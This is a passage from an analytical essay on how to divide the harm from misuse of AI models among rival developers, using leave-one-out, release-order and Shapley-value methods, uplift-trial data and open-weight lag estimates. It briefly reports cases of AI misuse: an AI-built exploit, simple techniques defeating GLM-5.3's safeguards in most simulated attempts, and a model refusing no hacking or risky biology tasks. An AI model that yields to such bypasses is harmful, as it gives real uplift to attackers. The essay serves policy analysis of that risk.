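Starting from the attacks instead of the accounts avoids some of these problems. Google also investigates break-ins for clients, and in May 2026 it reported the first case it had found of criminals with an AI-built exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model, because the code was full of textbook explanations and included a made-up severity score. It did not believe the model was Gemini. The harm this exploit might have done therefore belongs in the total,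 but Google couldn't say which model to attribute it to.

With evidence like this, a share such as 40% is a guess, and it is more honest to show how the total changes with it. If w is the share of attackers who use only A, the total for A, B and C is 100 − 40w, which ranges from 60 if everyone uses only A to 100 if nobody does. An analyst confident that w was below one half could narrow this to between 80 and 100.

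### Trials in which people can use any model

An uplift trial recruits ordinary volunteers, so it doesn't depend on catching attackers. Researchers give some of the volunteers AI, withhold it from the others, and compare how well the two groups do on tasks like those an attacker would face. The result bears on the stand-alone value v({i}) if the researchers provide only model i, and on v(S) if they let people use any model in the whole set S.

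*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless stand-ins for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet along with all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People in the AI group could switch between models or use several at once. The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks.

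| Share completing the three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The AI group did no better on the main measure, but it did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive in culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, which narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

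The trial was too small for its main result to settle much. So few people in either group finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The forecasts are arguably more informative. Experts greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, and they expected AI to more than double the success rate. SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks also rely on people's judgments of how much AI would help, and those judgments may be too high as well.

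The trial limits v for a whole set of models at once. As long as an extra model never leaves an attacker worse off, no smaller set can add more harm than the full one. If all the models from these companies together make a typical task at most 2.62 times as likely to succeed, then no single model or pair of them can raise the chance of success by more than that for the same people on the same tasks. A trial of one model would not limit the estimates for the other models, or for two models used together.

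Converting this into units of harm takes more assumptions. Suppose attempts by novices using only the internet would do 10 units of expected harm a year, and harm rises in proportion to success. The central estimate of v(S) for novices is then 4.2 units, with a range from −2.6 to 16.2. This covers only one of the four factors in SaferAI's formula. Hong and colleagues paid their volunteers by the hour, so the trial can't show whether AI would lead more people to try, or to try more often.

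The conditions of the trial also shift the result in different directions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests, so participants could get more help than ordinary users would. The result is therefore closer to what the models can do than to their accessible uplift. But the researchers blocked models from companies outside the trial, including open-weight models, so S was smaller than the set a real attacker could choose from. S also changed during the final weeks, when OpenAI and Anthropic released new models and the AI group got access to them.

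Participants chose their own models, so the result includes their mistakes in choosing. An analyst estimating what real novices would do should probably keep those mistakes in, but one worried about a well-advised attacker should not, because the trial may understate what a skilled user could get from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones are much more capable.

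A model's share of the text that people exchanged with AI in the trial is a poor guide to how much credit it deserves for helping them. Hong and colleagues logged amounts of text ranging from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

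Measuring every value of v(S) by experiment would be very expensive. Even if each company's models counted as one, three companies would form seven sets, so the trial would need eight groups, including one with only internet access. At about 75 people per group, the number Hong and colleagues had planned for, that is 600 people, which would still be too few because the differences between sets are smaller than the difference between having AI and not having it. In the original example, C adds 100 units on its own but only 10 on top of B, and detecting an effect one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people. A cheaper trial would have just two groups, one with every model and one with every model except C.

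## Measuring what one model adds by removing it

A trial that gave one group every model and another group every model except C would estimate C's leave-one-out contribution, which is how much total added harm would fall if C disappeared and the other models stayed. If N is the set of all existing models, the leave-one-out contribution of model i is:

v(N) − v(N without i)

Removing C lowers v by v({A, B, C}) − v({A, B}) = 100 − 90 = 10 units a year. Removing A or B alone lowers it by 100 − 100 = 0, because attackers who lose either one still have C.

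An analyst can also start from a world with no AI models and add just one. The result, v({i}), is that model's stand-alone contribution. Or the analyst can record how much the total rose when each model was released, which gives that model's release-order contribution.

| Contribution | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stand-alone | 60 | 90 | 100 | 250 |
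| Release order A, B, C | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Release order C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

These calculations differ only in which other models they assume attackers already have. So in any release order, the first model gets its stand-alone contribution and the last gets its leave-one-out contribution.

Release-order contributions always add up to the total, but they are very sensitive to dates. Suppose A is already out, and B and C are due in the same week. If B comes out a day before C, B gets 30 units of yearly harm and C gets 10. If C comes out first, C gets 40 and B gets none. The order shifts 30 units from one company to the other, even though attackers have the same three models by the end of the week either way. This method also gives each company a reason to let the other release first.

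### Overlap and double counting

The leave-one-out contributions of A, B and C add up to only 10 of the 100 units because the models are substitutes. The shortfall grows as models become more alike. Suppose another company releases D, which is exactly as strong as C. The total stays at 100, and attackers could now lose any one of the four models and do just as much harm, so every leave-one-out contribution is zero. C's contribution drops from 10 to 0 even though C and its safeguards have not changed. The measure therefore assigns no harm to a company whose model others have copied, or to the companies that copied it.

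When models are complements, leave-one-out contributions instead add up to more than the total. For example, models X and Y might add 10 units each alone but 100 together. Removing either one leaves 10 units, so each has a leave-one-out contribution of 90. These add up to 180 because each includes the 80 units that need both models. The stand-alone contributions add up to only 20 because they leave those 80 units out.

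Each 90 is still a correct prediction. A regulator who could stop only one of the two models would prevent 90 units of harm. But adding the two figures together is a mistake, because stopping the other model as well would prevent only 10 more.

The problem nearly disappears when each model creates an independent chance of the same rare disaster. For the three models with chances of 6%, 9% and 10%, the leave-one-out contributions add up to about 210 of the 230 units, because attempts with two different models would seldom both succeed.

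Leave-one-out contributions also change a lot if attackers don't all pick the best model. Suppose again that 40% of attackers use only A and the rest use the best model available, so that the total is 84. Removing A stops the 40% from using AI at all and lowers the total by 84 − 60 = 24 units. Removing C lowers it by 84 − 78 = 6, because only 60% of attackers were using C. A's contribution rises from 0 to 24 and C's falls from 10 to 6. The weakest model now contributes four times as much as the strongest, so a regulator who ranked the models by ability would target the wrong one first.

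A's figure of 24 depends on the guess that its loyal users would stop using AI without it. If a share r of them moved to the best remaining model, B and C would together add 60 + 40r units, and A's contribution would be 24 − 40r. It reaches zero when 60% of them move. If they all move, it is −16, meaning that withdrawing A would increase the harm by 16 units a year. The real value of r is unknown, but it probably isn't zero, since at least one network that OpenAI banned later used Anthropic's service.

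### The same choice in climate science

Climate scientists face this choice when they estimate how much one country or oil company has contributed to global warming. They can run a climate model with everyone's emissions and then run it again without that emitter's. Or they can start from a pre-industrial world and add only that emitter's emissions. The two methods give fairly similar answers for temperature, because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide emitted. They can give very different answers for damage, because damage probably rises faster than temperature.

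Suppose five emitters have each caused 0.3°C of warming, 1.5°C in all, and damage grows with the square of the warming, a common assumption in economic models of climate change. Total damage is then 1.5² = 2.25 units. Without one emitter it would be 1.2² = 1.44, so removing that emitter reduces damage by 0.81. One emitter acting alone would cause 0.3² = 0.09. Summed over all five emitters, the reductions from removal equal 180% of total damage and the stand-alone damages equal 20%, the same percentages as for X and Y.

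An oil company in court would therefore prefer the method that adds it to an empty world, while the people suing it would prefer the one that removes it from the real world. The preferences reverse for AI models that are substitutes, so A's developer would prefer the removal method, which gives 0, to the addition method, which gives 60.

### Removing several models at once

The group contribution of a set of models T is v(N) − v(N without T), the harm that removing all of them together would prevent.

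| Models removed | Harm that remains | Harm saved | Sum of their leave-one-out contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| B and C | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Removing B and C together saves 40 units, though their separate contributions add up to only 10. The other 30 come from attacks that need B or C but work with either, so removing just one doesn't prevent them.

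This matters for companies that offer several models, as most large developers do. If one company makes both B and C, it can truthfully say that B adds nothing and C adds 10, while the company as a whole adds 40. It could even lower the figures for its individual models by releasing more of them. If it released a cheaper model that was just as useful to attackers as C, the leave-one-out contribution of each of its models would be zero. Measuring all of a company's models together removes that incentive.

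The result still depends on how the analyst groups the models, for example by company, by country or by whether their weights are open. It makes sense to choose the group that a proposed decision would affect.

### Matching the figure to the decision

The leave-one-out contribution is the relevant figure for a developer considering withdrawing a model, or for a regulator with authority over only one company, because everyone else's models will stay available. It is also the most that better safeguards on that model can achieve, which for C is 10 units a year.

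A law that binds every developer affects all of their models, so lawmakers need to know the models' group contribution. If they added up the leave-one-out contributions instead, they would expect a law that stopped all misuse of A, B and C to prevent 10 units of harm a year, when it would really prevent 100.

The stand-alone contribution is useful for planning because the other models may change. If the developers of B and C fixed their safeguards completely, A's leave-one-out contribution would rise from 0 to 60 without any change to A. A's developer should know that number in advance. The stand-alone contribution is also the easiest to estimate, because the developer can test its own model without knowing anything about its rivals. But if models are complements, it can be far too low, as it is for X and Y.

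Release-order contributions suit a one-time decision a developer makes on release day, when it compares a new model with those already out. They go out of date as later models arrive. Setting a limit from any of these figures also requires deciding how much total harm to accept.

### Harm brought forward in time

The figures so far are yearly rates for a fixed set of models. In practice C's extra 10 units a year last only until a rival catches up. Suppose C comes out when attackers already have A and B, and D, an equally strong model, comes out some time later. With C, yearly harm rises from 90 to 100 on the day C comes out. Without C, it makes the same rise on the day D comes out. The two histories differ only in between, so:

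harm brought forward = extra harm per year × length of the lead in years

If D arrives after six months, C is responsible for 10 × 0.5 = 5 units in total. If nobody ever matched C, its contribution would keep growing by 10 units every year.

Researchers have measured how long such leads last by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first publicly available closed model that scored as well and counted the days between the two releases. The scores came from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index keeps a common scale over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was on par with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Kimi's weights did. For Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, the lag was 175 days.

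Raschka also reports that Kimi was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, because 29 more days had passed since its weights came out. The 93-day figure measures how old the best open-weight abilities were on that date. The 64-day figure is the better estimate of Fable 5.1's lead, because attackers could download an equally capable model once Kimi's weights were out. Fable 5.2, the strongest public model in early December, was still ahead, so nobody yet knows how long its lead will last.

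For misuse in hacking, a measure of hacking ability is more relevant than a general one, and closed models' lead over open-weight models is longer on that measure. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October 2026 for the research group Epoch AI that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability from January 2026.

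If C's lead were as long as each of these, its release would bring forward the following harm:

| Measurement | Lead | Harm C brings forward |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 64 days | 1.8 units |
| Epoch AI, average for general ability in early 2026 | 4 months | 3.3 units |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo, general ability | 175 days | 4.8 units |
| AISI, hacking ability | 4 to 7 months | 3.3 to 5.8 units |
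| Barry, hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | 5.0 to 5.8 units |

The size of the step affects the result more than the choice of measurement does. If C had been the first modern model, it would have added 100 units a year, and a lead of six and a half months would have brought forward about 54 units.

These lags compare what models can do, but harm depends on how much help people can actually get from them. In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattack tools from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and never got past those of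 the Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, Zhipu AI. Still, in a SaferAI test described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks.

If the access rules on Mythos Preview worked, the model added little to the total, however capable it was, and GLM-5.3 is the release that made the harm happen sooner. GLM-5.3's lead would then be the time until another model gave attackers as much help. A closed model with good safeguards wouldn't count as that other model.

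Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight progress has settled the debate over restricting such models, because the abilities are spreading anyway. That is a fair description once an equivalent open-weight model exists. In the meantime, though, Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If fixing them cut the harm from the next model from 10 units a year to 8, the delay would keep preventing 2 units of harm a year after it ended, for as long as attackers would otherwise have used those flaws.

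A more serious weakness of the formula is that D's release date may depend on C. Rivals can learn from a leading model, train on its answers or spend more to catch up with it. Suppose D came out six months after C, but would have come out six months later than it did if C had never existed. The formula gives 5 units based on the measured lead, but the correct answer is 10. Measuring lags can't reveal this error, because every measured lag comes from a case where the leading model was released.

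Anthropic's chief executive accepts part of this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he also describes Anthropic's founding aim as making the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. That is a leave-one-out comparison for a whole company, and he hopes the company's contribution to risk is negative.

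Amodei's main argument is that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, partly to attract employees who care about them. If so, removing Anthropic would make other companies' models more dangerous, and v(S) misses this effect because it holds those models fixed. Nobody can observe the past decade without Anthropic to check his argument, and Amodei has an obvious stake in the answer.

### Weights that nobody can recall

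The developer of a closed model can act on a leave-one-out figure by switching off access. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that option. Even if the developer deletes the download page, people can keep and share the copies they already have, so the model stays available to attackers.

So open-weight models set a floor under total harm. If B's developer publishes its weights, the total can't fall below 90 whatever happens to A and C. Before the release, a regulator who could shut down all three models could have prevented all 100 units, but afterwards no decision about models can prevent more than 10.

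Leave-one-out contributions don't measure this loss. While C is available, B's contribution is zero both before and after B's developer publishes the weights. A regulator who relied on that zero would approve the publication and give up the chance to remove 90 units later. Anyone deciding on an open-weight release should therefore also look at the group contribution of the models that the release would make impossible to withdraw.

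Rivals also take longer to end an open-weight model's lead. If B is open and a closed model matches it, the closed model's developer can still withdraw that model or improve its safeguards, and B will remain available. Only another open-weight model can permanently replace B. A closed model's lead may also last longer for attackers with ordinary computers, because the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

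Thieves who copied a closed model's weights would create the same problem, and the developer couldn't undo it by closing accounts.

### Delaying a model instead of removing it

A developer can also postpone a model. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The company wants time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the delay.

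If dangerous capabilities that would do 1,000 units of harm a year also arrived six weeks later, the delay would prevent 1,000 × 42/365, or about 115 units. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which would prevent about 5 to 8 units.

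The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue during the six weeks. Researchers can keep improving their methods and use them when pretraining starts, which probably explains most of the gap between 42 days and two or three days. The estimate comes from a model of how AI progress will unfold, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the delay.

In the same model, a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI model to help develop the next one, causes longer delays. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid, AI-driven progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and by three and a half to five months, respectively. The figures for the longer wait assume that the rule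 starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All these medians come from very wide ranges. A waiting period probably has more effect than Anthropic's one-time delay because it applies to each model in turn.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the delay is "very substantial". Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks could use up much of a company's lead while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

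Lifland's estimate of two to three days also measures only timing, and Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security and alignment. Better security would not delay dangerous abilities. But if it prevented the theft of a model's weights, it could easily matter more than a few days' delay, because the company could still restrict the model or shut it down.

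## Dividing the whole total with Shapley values

Release-order contributions always add up to the total, but they can change if two companies swap release dates. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what people earn by cooperating that doesn't depend on the order in which they actually joined. It gives each person the average of what they would add across every possible order of joining the group.

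Models A, B and C can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Average | 20 | 35 | 45 |

A's Shapley share is therefore 20 units of harm a year, B's is 35 and C's is 45. The shares add up to 100 because the contributions in every row do.

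### The formula and its four properties

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, since 20 models could arrive in more than two quintillion orders. But what a model adds depends only on which models are already there, and it doesn't matter in which order those arrived. The general formula groups the orders accordingly:

share of model i = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of models, S is a set of models that leaves out i, and s is the number of models in S. The sum runs over all such sets, including the empty one. An exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to the number before it, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which the models in S, and no others, arrive before i.

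With three models, that fraction is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if S contains just one. C adds 100 units to a world with no models, 40 to a world with only A, 10 to a world with only B, and 10 to a world with both. C's share is 100/3 + 40/6 + 10/6 + 10/3 = 45.

Averaging over all orders may sound like only one of many reasonable methods. The argument for it rests on four properties, which Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) list in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*:

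- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two models that would add the same harm to every set of the other models get the same share.
- Null player: a model that would add nothing to any set of the others gets nothing.
- Linearity, or additivity: if an analyst splits the harm into parts and divides each part separately, a model's shares of the parts add up to its share of the whole.

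The Shapley value is the only rule that has all four. (Shapley himself needed only three axioms, according to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, because one of them covers both efficiency and the null player.)

The example shows why only one division satisfies the four properties. Additivity lets the analyst divide each part of the 100 units separately. The models are interchangeable for the 60 units that any one of them would make possible, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 20. A adds nothing to the 30 units that need B or C, so it gets none of them, and B and C get 15 each. C gets the last 10. Any rule with the four properties must therefore give A 20 units, B 20 + 15 = 35 and C 20 + 15 + 10 = 45.

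### The cost of a runway

Airports have used the same calculation to set landing charges. A shared runway long enough for the largest plane also serves all the smaller ones at no extra cost, so the cost of serving any group of planes is the cost of serving its largest. Similarly, the harm from a set of substitutes is the harm its strongest model would do. *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (Littlechild and Owen, 1973) showed that a simple rule others had already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value.

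The rule divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among all the planes that need it. For AI models, the analyst sorts them by accessible uplift from the weakest, u₁, to the strongest, uₙ. Then:

share of model k = u₁/n + (u₂ − u₁)/(n − 1) + … + (uₖ − uₖ₋₁)/(n − k + 1)

This rule needs only one number per model, its uplift. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, says that people often come up with the rule themselves when they first hear the problem. No group of models is assigned more than it would add on its own. For example, A and B together carry 55 units, less than the 90 they would add without C. A weaker model's share also doesn't depend on how far ahead the strongest model is. If C's uplift rose from 100 to 150, A would still carry 20 and B 35, and C would carry the other 95.

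Thomson describes several other rules that also cover the whole cost and never charge a group more than it would cost alone. Applied to the three models, they give very different answers:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| In proportion to stand-alone harm | 24 | 36 | 40 |
| Equal savings compared with stand-alone harm | 10 | 40 | 50 |
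| Each model carries only what it adds to the next weaker one | 60 | 30 | 10 |

So A's share could be anywhere from 10 to 60 even if everyone agreed on every fact about the harm. Additivity separates the Shapley value from the other rules. Thomson credits Pradeep Dubey with proving in 1982 that, for runway problems, no other rule both treats equals equally and is additive when the planes keep the same ranking by size. Under the proportional rule, which isn't additive, A's share would rise from 24 to 30 if C's uplift rose to 150, although nothing about A had changed.

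Still, additivity is the least obviously fair of the four properties. Someone who thinks stronger models should be assigned proportionally more of the harm could reasonably prefer 24, 36 and 40.

### Different attackers and combined models

Additivity is very useful when attackers differ. Suppose again that 40% of attackers use only A and would give up on AI without it, while the other 60% use the best model available. The first group causes 24 of the 84 total units, all of which go to A. The second group causes the other 60, which A, B and C share in the usual proportions, getting 12, 21 and 27. Adding the shares from both groups gives A 36 units, B 21 and C 27.

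But the 40% might switch to the best remaining model if A didn't exist. The total is still 84 because they still use A, but their 24 units now divide into −2 for A, 12 for B and 14 for C. A's share of these units is negative because adding A after B or C draws these attackers away from a better model and reduces the harm. Over both groups, A's share is only 10.

| Assumption | Total | A | B | C |
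|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the best model | 100 | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| 40% use only A and would give up without it | 84 | 36 | 21 | 27 |
| 40% prefer A and would switch without it | 84 | 10 | 33 | 41 |
| Independent chances of one disaster | 230 | 54 | 83 | 93 |

If every attacker preferred A and would switch without it, A's share of the whole total would be −5. Banks also sometimes get negative shares when they divide risk among trading desks. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) describes these as valid in theory but awkward in practice, and develops ways to remove them while keeping the total the same. With AI misuse, a negative share would give a developer credit for diverting attackers to a mediocre model, which a regulator is unlikely to accept.

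When two models are complements, the Shapley value equally divides the risk that requires both. Suppose models X and Y would each add 10 units of risk alone but 100 together. Then 80 units require both, and each model gets its own 10 plus half of the 80, for a total of 50.

The equal split does not reflect which developer could more easily have prevented the combination. X and Y would each get 50 even if X were a specialised model that its developer could easily restrict to vetted users and Y were a general model used by millions.

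### Copies, and who counts as one player

Suppose C's developer releases a second model that gives attackers exactly the same help as C. Total harm stays at 100, but the first 60 units are now split four ways, the next 30 three ways, and the last 10 two ways. A's share falls to 15, B's falls to 25, and C and its copy get 30 each, so C's developer is assigned 60 units instead of 45. With ten identical models, it would be assigned about 87.

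Han and colleagues studied this effect in data markets, where a seller might list the same dataset under several names to get paid more than once. They proved that the Shapley value doesn't prevent this when each player adds less the more players are already present. One of their examples has the same mathematical form as attackers choosing the best model. In it, each customer uses whichever open facility suits them best, and the value of a set of facilities is the customers' total benefit.

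A data seller gains from copies, but the incentive is reversed for harm. An AI developer that released two similar models would be assigned more harm, and its rivals less. This would be common, because large developers often release families of overlapping models.

One possible solution is to use the Banzhaf value, a common measure of voting power, which averages a model's contributions over all sets of the other models, weighting every set equally. C's Banzhaf value is (100 + 40 + 10 + 10)/4 = 40, and if its developer releases a copy, each of the two gets 20, so the developer's figure stays the same. But the values of A, B and C are 15, 30 and 40, which add up to only 85, and with the copy the sum drops to 62.5. The Banzhaf value solves the problem of copies but gives up efficiency, the property that the shares add up to the total, which made Shapley values attractive.

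It's better to keep the Shapley value and treat developers as the players. The analyst then asks what harm would be possible if only certain companies' models existed. C's developer has an uplift of 100 with or without the copy, so its share stays at 45.

A developer that wants a figure for each model can divide its share afterwards. Game theorists call this two-stage method the Owen value. It uses the Shapley value to split the total among groups, then again to split each group's share among its members. *Cost allocation problems on highways with grouped users* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Davila-Pena and Casas-Méndez, 2023) applied it to tolls on a Spanish motorway, with truckers and frequent travellers as groups. Earlier researchers had used it for landing fees, grouping planes by airline.

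Grouping creates a different incentive, though, because it can reward mergers. On the Spanish motorway, users in groups generally paid less than they would have individually. Similarly, if the companies that make B and C merged, their combined share would fall from 80 to 70 and A's would rise from 20 to 30, although no model had changed. But a merger is much harder to arrange than a second release.

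Open-weight models also make it hard to define the players. Suppose B is open, and ten people publish slightly modified versions that are just as useful to attackers as B. If each counts as a separate player, the eleven versions of B together receive 78 units, A's share falls to about 5, and C's falls from 45 to 17. To avoid this, the analyst would have to count modified copies together with the original, and decide how much someone must change a model before it counts as new.

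### Why A carries 20 units

A's developer could object that the Shapley value assigns A 20 units even though removing A would prevent no harm. If every attacker uses the best model, no one has used A in an attack. All 20 units come from the two orders in which A arrives first, and if C was released first, neither of those orders happened.

The main reply is that other developers could make the same argument. If a rival matched C, every developer could correctly say that its own model made no difference to the 100 units of harm. A rule that accepts the argument from one developer has to accept it from all. Also, A adds no harm only because B and C are available.

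Incentives are another reason to divide the total this way. Suppose each developer had to pay in proportion to its share. If C's developer made its safeguards perfect, C's share would drop to zero, and the shares of A and B would rise to 30 and 60. B's developer would then have a stronger reason to fix its own safeguards, and if it did, A's share would be the remaining 60. Each developer saves more by improving its safeguards than the improvement is worth on its own. But the harm reaches zero only when all three have improved their safeguards, and a developer whose share was zero from the start would have no reason to do so.

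This justifies treating the 20 units as A's share of the danger that the models pose together. But the figure isn't a forecast, and if a regulator withdrew A, harm would fall by less than 20 units. The 20 units are harder to defend as A's share of the blame for attacks that have already happened, because A was available but not used.

### Estimating worlds that never existed

The runway rule works only when models are pure substitutes. Otherwise the formula needs v(S) for every set of models, or about a million values for 20 models.

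The main obstacle is estimating the values of v(S), not computing power. Scaringi and Bianchetti recommend drawing orders at random and averaging the contributions in them. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of players for the exact method but only in proportion to it for sampling, so sampling is practical for tens of business units in a bank. For 20 AI models, 1,000 random orders would need at most 20,000 values of v(S) instead of a million. A bank can calculate each value by running its risk model on part of its portfolio, but an analyst of AI misuse has to estimate what attackers would have done if a different set of models had existed.

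The result then depends on what it means for a model to be absent. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe the same difficulty in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a review of methods that explain a machine-learning model's prediction by giving each input a share of it. A program can't leave out an input, so the analyst has to put some other value in its place. In one of their examples, the analyst uses zero when a person's gender is missing. A man's gender then gets a share of 0 if zero also stands for male and −10 if it stands for female, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

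A's loyal users pose a similar problem. A's share is 36 if they would stop using AI without A and 10 if they would switch, and records of present misuse can't show which they would do.

Because Shapley values are additive, an analyst who thinks the two possibilities equally likely can average A's two shares to get 23 units, without repeating the calculation. But averaging doesn't resolve the uncertainty, and an analyst who assigns different odds will get a different share.

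### Shapley values for banks and portfolios

Financial regulators face a similar problem, because they want to limit the risk of a system-wide banking crisis but can only set rules for individual banks. In *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (2009), Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, proposed using Shapley values to divide the total risk among institutions. They measured this risk as the average loss in the worst 0.2% of cases, and applied the method to 20 large international institutions using data from the end of 2007.

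The institution with the largest share of the risk was also the largest, but the one with the fourth-largest share was among the smallest, because it was comparatively likely to fail. In simulations, a bank's share grew faster than its size. In one simulated system, the big banks were about five times as large as the small ones and had about 18 times the share. Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio (2016) later proved in *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* that, all else equal, a bank's share rises more than proportionally with its size.

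Similarity tends to raise banks' shares of systemic risk but lower AI models' shares of misuse risk. When Tarashev and colleagues made half of the banks in a simulated system more dependent on a shared source of risk, that half's share rose from 44% to 60%. Similar banks tend to fail together, and it takes many failures at once to cause a crisis, so they behave like complements. Similar AI models tend to be substitutes, so each one's share falls as more of them appear. A regulator therefore can't simply apply to AI the lesson from banking that similar institutions deserve stricter rules.

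Because the estimates are uncertain, Tarashev and colleagues suggest sorting institutions into a few broad bands instead of relying on exact figures. For AI models the bands would have to be very broad, since A's share changes from 10 to 36 depending on a single unknown about attackers' habits.

Banks' shares of the same total depend on how the analyst defines a bank's importance. Drehmann and Tarashev (2011), in *Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks*, compare two approaches. One measures how much of the loss in a crisis comes directly from each bank. The other measures how much each bank adds to the risk of the system, including by passing trouble on to others. If a loan between two banks makes a crisis more dangerous, the first approach assigns the extra risk entirely to the lender, and the second splits it equally between lender and borrower. The two approaches gave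 substantially different results for 20 large banks, and Drehmann and Tarashev advise regulators to choose the one that matches their own idea of importance.

### Shapley values in AI

No published study seems to have used Shapley values to divide misuse risk among rival AI models, but two papers apply them to related problems. *AME* (2026) uses them to divide revenue among contributors to a generative AI system, such as the owners of the training images and of the base model. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses them to trace a disaster in a system of several agents back to individual actions.

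The closest work is SaferAI's estimate for cyberattacks, in which Murray and colleagues divided the increase in damage among the four factors in their formula. Because the factors multiply, they divided the logarithm of the damage, so each factor's share depends only on how many times larger AI makes that factor. If AI tripled the number of attackers and doubled their success rate, damage would rise sixfold, and log 3 / log 6, or 61%, of the increase would be attributed to the number of attackers.

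The number of attempts per attacker did not have the largest share in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts predicted that more attempts would raise the risk of getting caught and that attackers would lack the infrastructure for them. Murray and colleagues also divided the change in the probability of success among the steps of an attack. Gaining access to a network and running malicious code were among the most influential steps, though the results varied between scenarios.

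These figures don't distinguish between developers, but an analyst could use SaferAI's method to approximate v(S). For each set of models, the analyst would enter the best score by any model in the set on each of the two hacking tests the method uses. The results would overstate the harm from well-protected models, because the method leaves out safeguards.

### Usage shares

A much simpler method divides the total according to how much of the observed misuse ran through each model:

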